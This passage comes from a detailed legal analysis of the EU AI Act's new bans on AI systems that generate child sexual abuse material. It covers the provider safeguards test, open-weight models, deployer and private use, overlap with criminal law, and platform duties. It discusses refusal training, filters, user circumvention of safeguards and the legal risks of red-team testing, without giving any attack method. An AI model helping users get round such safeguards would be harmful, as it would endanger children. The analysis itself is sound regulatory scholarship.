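According to Rigotti and colleagues, the Commission's 2024 proposal specifies that realistic images include "reproductions or representations", wording that aims to cover avatars and other digitally generated depictions. This change could bring within the definition some lifelike characters whose status is now doubtful.

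The proposal would also extend the definition to advice, guidance or instructions, in any form, on committing child sexual abuse. Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse* reports that the June agreement covers the possession and distribution of such instructions. Lawmakers could cover them by creating a separate offence or by keeping them in the definition of CSAM. If they remain in the definition and point (bb) follows the new wording, the AI Act's ban, which now concerns images, would extend to chatbots that write such instructions.

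Point (bb) refers to points (c) and (e) of a particular directive but does not state whether the reference follows later changes to that directive. The letters (c) and (e) may disappear. In the copy of the 2024 proposal published by EU Monitor, a website that tracks EU legislation, the definitions are numbered, starting with "child" as point 1.

EU recasts usually provide that references to the old law count as references to the new one, and they include a table matching the old provisions to the new. If the repeal clause in the final recast treats references this way, the AI Act's ban would take on the new definition without further amendment. Otherwise, lawyers could argue that the 2011 wording still governs the ban even after the criminal law has changed.

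## Which AI systems and uses are prohibited

Almost any capable image generator could, under some conditions, produce a picture that meets the directive's definition of CSAM, so point (bb) alone would come close to banning image generators altogether. The European Union's amending law avoids this by adding Article 5(1a), which narrows both new bans. A provider's compliance depends on what the system is for and how well the provider has protected it against misuse, while a deployer's depends on what the deployer is trying to make.

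### The test for providers

For CSAM, paragraph 1a comes down to three questions:

1. Is generating or manipulating CSAM the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not place it on the market or put it into service, whatever safeguards it has.
2. If not, is CSAM a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which a user can reach without significant technical modification? If the answer is no, the provider does not breach the ban.
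3. If the answer is yes, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards, which reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse that people observe or report? If it lacks them, the ban applies.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. An authority can therefore start with what the provider has published. A ban on illegal images in the terms of use is unlikely to outweigh advertising that promotes them. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, a blanket clause against certain uses does not help a provider whose marketing or examples make those uses foreseeable. Those guidelines do not govern Article 5, but the Act has only one definition of intended purpose.

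Few providers will openly offer a system for making CSAM, so most disputes under point (bb) will be about foreseeability and safeguards. Under paragraph 1a, a system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions can make the generation of CSAM foreseeable. For example, a function for editing photographs of people is easier to misuse this way than one for drawing floor plans.

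"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, so it applies even if a provider never considered the risk. After the Grok episode and several years of hotline reports, the provider of a photorealistic image generator would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

The word "reproducible" appears to exclude freak results. Paragraph 1a does not set a rate, and a sensible reading is that a result is reproducible if a user could get the same kind of result again by similar means, even if this does not happen often.

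The limit on technical modification protects providers from responsibility for what a determined expert might turn their system into. Typing a request or uploading a picture does not modify the system, but rebuilding much of it is clearly a significant modification. The law does not define the threshold between these cases, and that threshold may shift because changes that once took specialist skill tend to become easier.

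For most general-purpose image generators, then, the answer to the question about foreseeability will probably be yes. Their providers' compliance depends on safeguards.

### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12, which appears in full in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the kinds of safeguard lawmakers had in mind but does not define them. The descriptions below therefore follow ordinary industry usage.

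| Safeguard | What it does | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes illegal or unsuitable material from the training data | In the model |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | In the model |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Build limits into the system's standing instructions and into what it can return | In the software around the model |
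| Runtime prompt guardrails | Check a user's request before the system acts on it | In the software around the model |
| Content classification and filtering | Sort images by content and block forbidden ones | In the software around the model |
| Usage restrictions | Limit who can use a function, or for what | In the software and the terms of use |
| Abuse detection | Looks for patterns of use that suggest misuse | In the provider's running service |
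| Notice and action | Gives people a way to report misuse and the provider a procedure for responding | In the provider's organisation |

The recital lists measures that safeguards "could include", so a provider can leave some out or use others. Paul Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering training data, classifying user inputs and system outputs, and moderating content. Together, these measures cover training, the request and the output, so if one stage fails, another may still block prohibited material.

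Cleaning the training data is a safeguard, and it can also make CSAM a less foreseeable outcome, because foreseeability depends partly on how a system was trained. A narrow system with carefully chosen training data might pass the test on foreseeability alone, but a broad image generator is much less likely to.

Recital 12 mentions monitoring and reporting misuse as an optional safeguard, but only for providers who keep effective control of the system, for example through a website. Any such monitoring must comply fully with EU privacy and data protection law, so the ban does not by itself allow a provider to keep and inspect everything its customers upload.

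### How much protection is enough

While the bill was under negotiation, Seck and Maier complained that it gave little detail about which safeguards would suffice. The final article still does not define "reasonable and adequate", but Recital 12 gives some guidance. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must take into account known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

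The "state of the art" changes over time, so a filter that is good enough in December 2026 may not be in 2028. "Demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence, such as test results, and that installing a well-regarded product is not enough. Gathering that evidence is legally risky when the material is CSAM, which is one reason the "without right" defence matters to AI companies.

The law is less clear about how much allowance a small company gets. Recital 12 refers to what is reasonable for the specific *system*, and a two-person start-up can release a very powerful one. The same amending law explicitly requires the quality-management rules for high-risk systems to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. Paragraph 1a has no such wording. A small provider can still argue that some measures are unreasonable for its product, but being small is probably not a defence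 by itself.

The recital also sets a lower standard than Article 5(1a), which refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Under the recital, a sufficient reduction in its likelihood is enough. Suppose a service receives 100 attempts a day to obtain CSAM. Safeguards that stop 99% of them would let one through each day, or 365 a year. The provider could argue that this is a large reduction, but an authority could reply that a daily failure is not reliable prevention, especially if competitors stop 99.9% of attempts.

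The milder reading is more plausible because the article requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures and no safeguard is perfect. But a recital cannot override an article, and a provider that knows its system fails every day would be taking a legal risk.

The safeguards must correct misuse as well as prevent it. This applies to misuse that the provider observes or that others report, including, under recital 12, circumvention of the safeguards. A provider with excellent filters could therefore still fail the test if nobody reads complaints. So could a provider that fixes only part of a problem, as X reportedly did in January when its restriction left the separate Grok app unaffected.

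The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that may provide more detail. The draft adds the Commission's interpretation of the two bans to its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which contain legal explanations and practical examples but, the Commission states, are not binding. The draft could still change after the consultation, but providers have had to comply with the bans since the day it appeared.

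The criticism is partly right. The recital gives "reasonable and adequate" some meaning by tying it to industry practice and measurable results, but neither the recital nor non-binding guidelines can give a provider a guaranteed safe threshold. The argument for leaving the standard open is that a fixed list of compulsory filters would soon be out of date, and a provider could install everything on it without checking whether the system was safe. The drawback is that careful providers will not know exactly how much is enough until authorities and courts have decided some cases.

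### Three hosted services

Suppose a provider runs a purpose-built nudification app on its own servers and advertises that it can produce nude pictures of anyone in a photograph. The provider is in breach of point (ba) because the app's purpose is evidently to make non-consensual intimate material. An app for intimate images of consenting adults could be lawful, but under recital 12 its provider should distribute it in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proven.

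Point (bb) applies separately to the same app. If the provider's advertising or design invites pictures of children, CSAM is part of the intended purpose and no safeguard can make the app lawful. If the provider says the app is for adults only, the purpose is less clear, but misuse is easy to foresee because users choose which photographs to upload. The provider then needs reliable safeguards against pictures of children. Without them, the app would breach point (bb) even if it recorded adults' consent perfectly.

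Another example is a general image generator that people use through a website for advertisements, book covers and holiday cards. Its purpose is not to produce CSAM, but its capabilities make that foreseeable. The provider has cleaned the training data, trained the model to refuse, and installed filters on both requests and finished images. Staff act on reports and suspend abusive accounts. The generator is probably lawful if tests show that these measures work about as well as the best in the industry.

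Under the recital's interpretation, one forbidden image that gets through would not prove a breach. It would reveal a weakness for the provider to correct, and a provider that knew of a weakness and left it uncorrected would be in a much worse position. Some providers may prefer to refuse all nudity so that their software doesn't have to judge a figure's age. The ban does not require this, and doing so would also block lawful artistic and medical images.

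If that generator had no filters, refusal training or complaints procedure, its provider would then fail the test on safeguards, even though the system's purpose and capabilities would be unchanged. A prohibition in the terms of use would count as a usage restriction, but a written rule alone does little to prevent misuse.

An authority could probably act before anyone had used the unfiltered generator to produce CSAM. Paragraph 1a concerns foreseeable and reproducible outcomes, so tests or knowledge of very similar systems might be enough. The provider could make the generator lawful again by adding adequate safeguards. If a system exists to produce CSAM, safeguards do not make it lawful unless the provider also changes its purpose.

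A company that builds an app on another company's generator and sells the app under its own name is the app's provider, even if it did not train the model. It can rely on the generator's safeguards only as far as they work in the finished app. If it adds a photo-editing function that the generator lacked, it needs to check whether the existing filters cover that function.

### Openly released models

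An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. In an image generator, it consists largely of weights, the numbers set by training. An AI system is a working product that combines a model with other parts, such as an interface, filters and the software that runs the model. Under Recital 97 of the original AI Act, a model needs further components to become a system.

Article 5 bans practices involving AI *systems*, so someone who publishes only a file of weights can argue that they have not placed an AI system on the market. The argument is weaker if the release includes an interface or ready-to-run software, because the user then receives something close to a finished product. Recital 12 mentions "open-source releases" when it discusses how providers should correct misuse, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

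The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act apply even to free and open-source systems, many of which Article 2(12) otherwise exempts from the Act's rules.

If a developer openly releases a general image generator with the software to run it, the answers about purpose and foreseeability are the same as for the hosted generator, but safeguards are harder to maintain. The effects of data cleaning and refusal training remain in the model when someone downloads it, but account suspension and abuse detection are lost because they depend on a service that the developer runs. The developer can include a filter with the download but no longer controls how each copy operates.

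Correcting a model after an open release is harder still. The provider of a hosted service can protect every user by installing a better filter once. The developer of an openly released model can publish an improved version, withdraw the old download and warn people who built products on it, but these steps don't change the copies already on other people's computers.

Recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, given how the provider released it. This is a concession to open releases, but it does not relax the standard for prevention, which covers foreseeable circumvention without significant technical modification. A developer who knows that later correction will be weak has good reason to do more before release. An authority could reasonably expect this, although it is not explicit in the recital.

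Tools on model-sharing sites often fall far short of that. Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web that a European watchdog had audited image tools on one such site and found that only 3% had any moderation. The audit concerned sexualised images of women, and a lack of moderation in the tool itself does not prove a breach, since safeguards inside the model also count under the law. But the finding suggests that many publishers of these tools would struggle to show an authority what they had done to prevent misuse.

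A developer might argue that the ban does not cover a model it placed on the market in 2024, before the ban existed. The law firm Paul Weiss takes a stricter view, that the prohibited practices had to stop by 2 December 2026. The duty to correct misuse supports this view, since it makes sense only if a provider's responsibilities continue after release. But if a developer no longer distributes an old model, it is hard to see what practice it would have to stop.

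Anyone who downloads an open model and builds an app on it becomes the app's provider and must pass the whole test. Authorities can then act against that provider even when the original developer has complied or is out of reach. This does not help when a user runs the model at home and offers nothing to anyone else.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of politicians, recommends that the EU's rules also cover "gateway" sites, which direct visitors to nudification tools, and the misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The brief's search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament found 22 members on gateway pages.

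A gateway page that only links to someone else's tool is not an AI system, and its owner is usually neither the provider nor a deployer of the tool. Article 5(1a) therefore does not cover the page, however much traffic it sends to a prohibited app. The brief concerns adults, but the same limit applies to point (bb). Other laws may still apply to the site.

### The ban on use

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system *for the purpose of* generating or manipulating the forbidden material. A provider can breach it through carelessness alone. The difference is reasonable because a provider can test and change the system, while most business users see only its interface.

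Whether a deployer breaches the ban depends on their purpose, whatever system they use. According to recital 12, the ban covers deployers who exploit a poorly protected system, circumvent safeguards, or misuse a lawful system that its provider intended for other uses. In the last case, the deployer can be in breach even though the provider has complied with the law.

An advertising agency that uses an unfiltered generator to design a cereal packet does not break the ban, even if the system unexpectedly returns a forbidden image. Criminal law governs what the agency may then do with the file. The agency also has good reason to tell the provider, since its report may show that the safeguards are failing.

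Authorities will usually have to infer a person's purpose from evidence such as the wording of requests, repeated attempts and what the person did with the results. The ban on use is harder to apply to a company that knows its automated image service sometimes produces CSAM but carries on because fixing it would be expensive, since producing CSAM is not the company's purpose. If the company offers the service under its own name, however, it is also a provider, and an authority can apply the stricter test for providers instead.

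It is also unclear whether the ban covers failed attempts. Point (bb) bans the use of a system "that generates or manipulates" the material. If filters block every request, a deployer could argue that the system generated nothing forbidden. An authority could answer that paragraph 1a depends on the deployer's purpose and does not mention success. The deployer's argument fits the wording of point (bb) slightly better, though the law would then treat two people with the same intention differently because one chose a safer tool.

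### Private use

Someone who makes CSAM at home for themselves appears to fall outside the ban on use, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal non-professional activity. Article 2(10), on the Act's scope, contains a similar exclusion for "purely personal" activity. Neither exclusion makes the conduct legal. According to recital 15 of the amending law, conduct covered by the bans may also violate criminal law.

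There are two weak arguments for a wider reading that would cover private users. Recital 12 describes deployers who circumvent safeguards, which sounds at least as much like individual users as like businesses, but it uses the word "deployer", which Article 3 defines. The Commission's press release states that the banned systems cannot be used in the EU, without mentioning private users, but a press release cannot change a definition in the law.

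A more promising argument concerns where private activity ends. A person who sells the images is probably acting in a professional capacity. Free distribution is less clear. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal information on the open internet was not a purely personal or household activity. By analogy, the personal-use limit might not protect someone who posts AI-generated CSAM on a public website. The analogy is imperfect because the definition of a deployer also contains the word "non-professional", and posting something publicly does not make it professional work.

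A private person might also count as a provider. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and the definition of a provider has no exception for personal activity, so someone who adapts an open model specifically to make CSAM could be putting a prohibited system into service. But a provider must do this "under its own name or trademark", which fits a product better than software on a home computer. A court might still treat such a person as a provider in a serious case, but it would be stretching rules that lawmakers wrote mainly for businesses.

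As currently worded, the ban on use most likely does not cover someone who makes CSAM privately and keeps it. The final guidelines can explain how the Commission views borderline cases, but they cannot amend Article 3.

The personal-use limit does not protect the tool's provider. Under paragraph 1a, a provider must guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and private customers are among the people most likely to misuse a consumer image generator. A provider can therefore breach the AI Act by failing to prevent a customer's misuse, even if the customer does not breach the Act.

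## How the ban fits with criminal law on child sexual abuse

Private customers who fall outside the AI Act's ban on use may still commit a crime under the national laws that implement the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011). National police, prosecutors and courts enforce those laws. Offenders can go to prison, whereas the main penalty under the AI Act is a fine.

Article 12 of the directive also requires states to be able to hold a company liable if someone in a leading position commits one of the directive's offences for its benefit, or if that person's poor supervision lets a subordinate do so. A more important difference between the two laws is that the directive's offences require intent. A provider that carelessly leaves an image generator without filters does not normally commit an offence under the directive, but it can breach the AI Act.

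### Which law applies to which act

The last column of this table shows what the recast directive should change, according to the summaries that lawmakers and campaigners published after the June 2026 agreement.

| Act | AI Act | Directive 2011/93/EU | Recast directive, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a purpose-built tool | Bans it | No separate offence, but the provider may be aiding and abetting production | Separate offence |
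| Offering a general-purpose tool without adequate safeguards | Bans it if CSAM is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome | Normally no offence | Normally no offence |
| Making an image | Bans businesses and professionals from using AI for this purpose | Production: maximum sentence of at least 3 years, with an optional exemption for some private images | Covers AI-generated material made for personal use |
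| Keeping an image | Does not apply | Possession: maximum sentence of at least 1 year, with the same optional exemption | Covers possession of AI-generated material |
| Sharing an image | Does not apply | Distribution or supply: maximum sentence of at least 2 years | Remains an offence |

A "maximum sentence of at least 3 years" means national law must allow a judge to impose three years or more in the most serious cases. The judge can impose less, and the directive does not govern how courts sentence individual offenders.

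States must also punish attempts to produce, distribute or supply CSAM. A person may therefore be guilty of attempted production even if a filter blocks every request, though it is unclear whether the AI Act's ban on use covers failed attempts. Article 11 of the directive requires states to let authorities confiscate equipment used in an offence.

The directive is weakest against people who make the tools. A provider who knowingly supplies a tool for producing CSAM may be an accomplice, but a prosecutor will usually have to connect the provider to a crime that someone else committed or attempted. That is difficult when the customers are anonymous or live abroad. Lenaers, the Dutch MEP who led Parliament's work on the recast directive, describes a "legal grey area" in some member states, both for designing such tools and for possessing what they produce (*A turning point for protecting Europe's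 children online*, 2026).

### The exemption for private images

The directive gives states two options that could limit its offences in AI cases. One, Article 5(7), lets them exempt material showing people who looked like children but were at least 18 when depicted. This exemption can apply to every offence in Article 5, including distribution, but it makes little sense for an invented figure.

Article 5(8) matters much more for AI. It lets a state exempt the production, acquisition and possession of CSAM if:

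- the material falls under the "realistic images" part of the definition;
- the person who made it keeps it solely for their own private use;
- no material from the other parts of the definition went into making it; and
- there is no risk that it will spread.

It is unclear whether an AI-generated image meets the condition about source material. If a model's training data included photographs of abuse, a prosecutor could argue that every image from that model depends on them. A defendant could answer that the directive refers to material used "for the purpose of its production", meaning that particular image's production. The prosecutor's reading better protects the children in the photographs, but few users know what a model's training data contained. The case for applying the prosecutor's reading is much stronger if the user chose a model that someone had adapted with abuse images.

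More troublingly, a state could exempt someone who turns a holiday photograph of a real child into a realistic nude image and keeps it, if the result counts only as a "realistic image". The photograph is not CSAM, so that person has arguably used no CSAM to make the image. A court could avoid this outcome by holding that the image also falls under a part of the definition that covers real children. That argument hardly affects whether the AI Act's ban applies, but it could decide a criminal case.

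The condition about spreading makes the exemption much narrower. An image from an online service passes through the provider's servers, where employees might see it or intruders might copy it, so it would be hard to show that there was no risk of it spreading. Someone who runs an openly released model on a home computer can meet the condition most easily, and the AI Act's ban on use most likely does not apply to that person either.

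In a state that uses the option in full, such a person could therefore make and keep fully synthetic CSAM without breaking either law. The exemption would not cover sending an image to anyone else.

Public statements give only a rough idea of how many countries have this gap. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, wrote in *No Loopholes* (2025) that many member states already had robust laws on AI-generated CSAM but that coverage was not uniform. That fits with Lenaers' reference to "some" states, but neither gives a number.

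### The campaign against the exemption

The European Commission proposed in 2024 to delete the private-use option. A footnote in the Council of the European Union's *The draft Directive on combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation*, a negotiating note from August 2024, records that "many delegations" from national governments disagreed with the deletion, while some opposed putting the option back. It does not give their reasons.

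In December 2024, ministers approved *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024) as their negotiating position. The draft kept the option but would have widened the exemption by dropping the condition that the images must carry no risk of spreading.

A government could defend such an exemption by arguing that criminal law should punish harm to other people, and that a fully synthetic image on a private computer harms nobody directly. It could add that police should spend their time on cases in which there is a child to rescue. But the first argument is difficult to reconcile with recital 11 of the Council's own draft, which describes accessing CSAM, whether real or only realistic, as often the first step towards hands-on abuse. If governments believe this, it is hard to see why they would exempt people who make the material for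 themselves.

IWF led a public campaign against the exemption and gave four reasons in September 2025:

- **Enforcement:** Police would struggle to tell personal use from distribution when one person may have hundreds of images.
- **Escalation:** Viewing CSAM of any type makes violence against children seem normal and can lead to contact offences.
- **Existing victims:** Developers often train AI models on abuse imagery, and offenders use pictures of known victims to create new scenes.
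- **Detection:** Platforms and police act more slowly when possession is legally ambiguous.

The enforcement argument is persuasive, especially against the Council's version. Investigators can look for evidence of sharing, but they may find little if messages were deleted or sent through encrypted services. The argument about existing victims is also strong, although the 2011 option does not cover images made from CSAM, so it already excludes at least some of these cases. However, it is difficult to prove what went into a model.

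The evidence on escalation is harder to interpret because, even if many contact offenders viewed CSAM first, the same sexual interest could explain both the viewing and the later abuse. Lawmakers may still reasonably decide not to take the risk that viewing leads to abuse. The argument about detection is stronger for images in cloud storage, where a company cannot tell who made a file or why, than for images that never leave their maker's computer, which a platform will not encounter.

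Fondation pour l'Enfance, a French child-protection foundation, joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in urging the Council to give up the exemption. By then Parliament had voted 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, for its own amendments (European Parliament, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*). IWF described Parliament's position as zero tolerance. It repeated its demand in March 2026 in *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, where it also called for penalties in line with those for in-person abuse.

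### The agreement of 22 June 2026

The campaigners appear to have won. ECPAT International, a network of organisations that work against the sexual exploitation of children, says in *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* that the new definition of CSAM clearly covers AI-generated content, "including when produced for personal use". The Internet Watch Foundation adds in *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) that possessing AI-generated CSAM will be a crime.

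Both statements came from supporters of the agreement before the legal text was final. On the day of the deal, ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, said it expected technical work on the text to continue for months. The exact wording matters because the old option is an exception to the offences and not part of the definition, so a broader definition would not remove it by itself.

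The other major change for AI is a separate offence for purpose-built tools. According to the IWF, it covers designing, adapting, distributing and supplying systems built specifically to generate CSAM. Prosecutors should therefore be able to act against a tool's maker without proving that a particular customer used it.

This offence would apply at an earlier stage than the AI Act, which does not ban development. It should also cover someone who adapts an open model and never offers it to anybody. In 2025 the IWF also asked for a ban on possessing models trained on abuse imagery, but its summary of the agreement does not mention one. Someone who only downloads a model that another person adapted may therefore not commit the new offence, but using the model to produce CSAM would still be an offence.

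The directive poses less legal risk to providers of ordinary image generators. Lenaers writes that it targets "intent and design" and does not criminalise general-purpose or open AI technologies. The AI Act will therefore remain the main EU law against providers that do not intend abuse but neglect their safeguards.

The agreement also creates offences of sexual extortion, livestreamed abuse and running online services for the purpose of abuse. During the negotiations in March, Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations* reported that a draft defined sexual extortion as threatening to disclose CSAM that depicts a child in order to get money, more material or something else from that child. If the final text keeps this definition, a threat to publish a nudified picture should qualify whenever the picture is CSAM, even if the child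 never sent the offender anything.

Producing, distributing or possessing instruction manuals for abuse also becomes illegal, with a penalty of up to two years in prison, according to *Ending child sexual abuse*, a press release from the liberal Renew Europe group (Gavrilova Nikolaeva, 2026). The Council's 2024 text removed these manuals from the definition of CSAM and put them under a separate offence. If the final directive does the same, the AI Act's ban will not cover chatbots that write such instructions.

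Companies that commit these crimes could face larger fines than before, but perhaps smaller ones than for breaching the AI Act, which is a product law. For offences such as producing or distributing CSAM, the Council's 2024 text of the directive required states to set maximum company fines of at least €8 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% under the AI Act. The final directive or national laws could set higher fines than the Council's text.

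None of these changes had become law by early December 2026, although Gavrilova Nikolaeva wrote in June that people with abuse manuals "now" face prison. The automated legislation tracker BILL records in *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* that the responsible parliamentary committee approved the agreement on 4 November. INHOPE said on 2 December that the agreement still had to be formally adopted.

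Governments will then have three years to change their criminal codes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*. If the new rules are adopted in early 2027, some countries may not apply the new offences until 2030. Lenaers expects the designers of abuse tools to face criminal liability in every member state, but the Council's draft states that Denmark is not taking part, so its own parliament will decide Danish law.

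### The "without right" defence

The "without right" defence exists because some people have to handle CSAM to fight it. Recital 17 of the directive lets states apply the defence to police investigations, the work of hotlines, and conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Each state decides how far to do so.

Recital 13 of the amending law, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, applies the same defence to the AI ban and mentions authorities that generate or manipulate CSAM to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime. National laws on this differ. Since 2020, Germany has allowed investigators to use wholly synthetic CSAM in undercover work if other methods would be hopeless or much harder. The recital does not give police a legal basis for doing this, so police elsewhere need one in their own country's law.

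Hotlines are in a similar position. The Council's 2024 text would protect organisations that act in the public interest against child sexual abuse, for example when a national authority has authorised them. States would decide which organisations qualify, and whether to authorise a whole organisation or only selected staff. A hotline analyst's legal protection could therefore still vary from one country to another.

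### Testing AI systems

Recital 13 also covers "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The testing must be legitimate and intended to assess whether the system complies with the ban.

If a safeguard fails during a test, the system may generate CSAM. The tester has then arguably produced it, the company possesses it, and anyone who sends the result to a colleague has transmitted it. Each of these acts can be an offence under the directive. A tester could argue that they were checking the safeguards and did not intend to produce anything illegal. That may not be enough in legal systems that treat knowingly accepting a likely result as intent.

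The recital offers less protection than it appears to, because the exception in point (bb) depends on a defence under national law, and a recital in an AI regulation cannot add one to a country's criminal code. If national law already has a defence for scientific or similar purposes, a court could read it broadly enough to include safety testing. A company testing in a country with a narrower defence would risk both enforcement by the AI regulator and criminal prosecution.

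The protection for hotlines in the Council's 2024 text would probably not cover AI companies that test their image generators. It is meant for organisations that fight child sexual abuse, which hardly describes a typical AI company. It also mentions possession, access and distribution but not production, which is the main risk in testing an image generator.

Providers can do some checks without creating an image. They can switch off image generation and measure how often the system refuses prohibited requests. They can also compare training data with hashes of known CSAM. The IWF's list contained more than 3 million such hashes in March 2026. These checks are useful, but they do not show what the complete system will do if its first safeguards fail.

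In November 2025, the UK government announced plans to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM. Authorised testers would know in advance that the law protects them, whereas testers in the EU have to examine each country's criminal law.

The IWF wants the EU to make testing before release compulsory, arguing that "Permitting testing is not the same as requiring it." The AI Act's evidence requirement comes fairly close to making testing compulsory, which makes the lack of an EU-wide authorisation to test more serious. A careful company may have to choose between weak evidence and the risk of prosecution, a risk that a careless company can avoid by not testing at all.

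### Tools that enhance seized images

Police who sharpen a seized image to find out where a child is rely on the "without right" defence. Recital 13 mentions the manipulation of CSAM by authorities, so the police are reasonably secure where national law gives them the necessary powers.

A company that sells software for enhancing seized CSAM faces more legal risk than its customers. If it designs a tool specifically for that use, the tool's intended purpose is to manipulate CSAM, and no safeguard can make it lawful. The company has to rely on the same defence as its customers, but that defence may not cover it, because national defences often protect people who handle the material and a software company may never do so.

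The ban is best read as allowing a company to supply a tool for a use that is itself lawful. This reading is supported by Recital 13, which provides that the ban should not prevent the *placing on the market* of a system where the defence applies. The directive also requires states to enable investigators to try to identify victims, in particular by analysing CSAM. It would be strange if the AI Act prevented companies from selling police the tools for that work. A company that sells across borders may still want written confirmation from each police force that the use is lawful in its country.

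### Punishing the same conduct twice

Recital 15 allows prosecutors to bring criminal charges over conduct that also breaches the AI Act. But member states must respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that nobody may be tried or punished twice for the same offence.

The principle can apply even if one of the penalties is officially an administrative fine. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, the EU's Court of Justice looks at how national law classifies it, what kind of offence it punishes and how severe it is. A fine of up to €35 million that is meant to punish a company could well count as criminal.

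Most cases will not raise the problem of double punishment because the two laws will apply to different people. If an authority fines a provider for missing safeguards and a court convicts a user of producing CSAM, each has been punished only once. The same is generally true when an authority fines a company and a prosecutor charges its director. In *Orsi and Baldetti*, a 2017 tax case, the Court of Justice held that the principle against double punishment did not apply because the two sets of proceedings concerned different persons.

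The overlap is clearest when a self-employed person uses an AI system at work to produce CSAM, which both breaches the AI Act's ban on use and is a crime under the directive. Once the recast directive applies, supplying a tool built for that purpose will raise the same issue. Two sets of proceedings can be lawful in such cases. In *bpost*, a 2022 judgment about a Belgian postal company, the Court accepted them if clear rules made the duplication predictable, the authorities coordinated their work, and the combined penalties were no harsher than the seriousness of the offence required.

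The order of the proceedings can therefore matter, because if an AI regulator first imposes a modest fine and it becomes final, the offender may argue that a later prosecution, with a possible prison sentence, is unlawful. Regulators who find evidence that someone has deliberately produced CSAM should contact the prosecutor before imposing a fine.

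## What online services may and must do about abuse material

When the AI Act's ban takes a nudification app off the market, the material people have already made with it stays on websites, in cloud storage and in private messages, where people can keep copying it. Other laws set out who must look for that material and who must remove it, depending mainly on where the file is. A hosting company must act once it knows about illegal material. A message service may search for CSAM, within limits, but does not have to. The EU has been working on a permanent law for both kinds of service since 2022.

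These laws formally treat AI-generated CSAM much like any other CSAM. Applying them to it is more complicated, because a newly generated image is not in any database of known material and a fully synthetic one may not show a real child.

### Notices to hosts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects hosts, meaning companies that store content for their users, from liability for illegal files they do not know about. A host that learns of such a file keeps this protection if it acts quickly to remove the file or block access to it. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything that users store. Hosts can still search voluntarily, and they do not lose the protection by doing so in good faith.

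Hosts often learn of a file through a notice. Every host must offer an easy electronic way to report content, and a notice should give the file's exact location and explain why it is illegal. People who report CSAM can stay anonymous, although those who report other illegal content normally have to give their name and email address. If a careful host could tell from the notice, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal, the DSA treats the host as knowing about it. The host must then act quickly, though the DSA sets no deadline in hours. A host that leaves the file online can lose its protection from liability, and national law decides what liability follows.

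The procedure is the same for AI-generated material. A host that receives a notice about a photorealistic image of an obviously young child does not need to work out how the image was made. An image of a synthetic figure who could be 17 or 20 is harder to judge, and a notice with no further explanation may not be enough to establish that the host knew it was illegal. Differences between national laws matter less for public posts than for private storage, because the 2011 directive's exemption for some privately made realistic images does not cover distributing them.

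Online platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations that a national DSA authority has recognised for their expertise, their independence from online platforms and the accuracy of their reports. The DSA's preamble mentions INHOPE's hotlines as the kind of organisation that could qualify, but each hotline has to apply. The status does not give them the power to order removal. The priority rule binds only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and it exempts most small ones. A company that only rents out server space does not have to prioritise these notices, but it must still act on a valid notice.

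The DSA also requires a host to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities, without being asked, if it suspects a crime involving a threat to a person's life or safety. The preamble gives offences under Directive 2011/93/EU as an example. This is the one part of the DSA where the origin of an image could make a legal difference, because a host could argue that a fully synthetic picture threatens nobody. Relying on that argument would be risky, because suspicion is enough to trigger the duty and a host can seldom be sure that no real child is involved. The argument is even weaker for manipulated material.

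### Why message services need an exception

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. For years it did not cover messaging apps or webmail, so companies that scanned messages for CSAM had to comply only with general data protection law. On 21 December 2020, a new legal definition brought messaging, webmail and internet calls under the directive, which has no specific exception for companies looking for child abuse. Member states can create one in national law, but not all have done so.

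The interim regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), fills that gap for a limited time. It lifts two of the directive's confidentiality rules for services that choose to detect, report and remove CSAM. Services may also look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan messages voluntarily, according to Reuter's article for the German news site Netzpolitik, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

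The exception has conditions:

- The service must use the least intrusive technology available and keep errors to a minimum.
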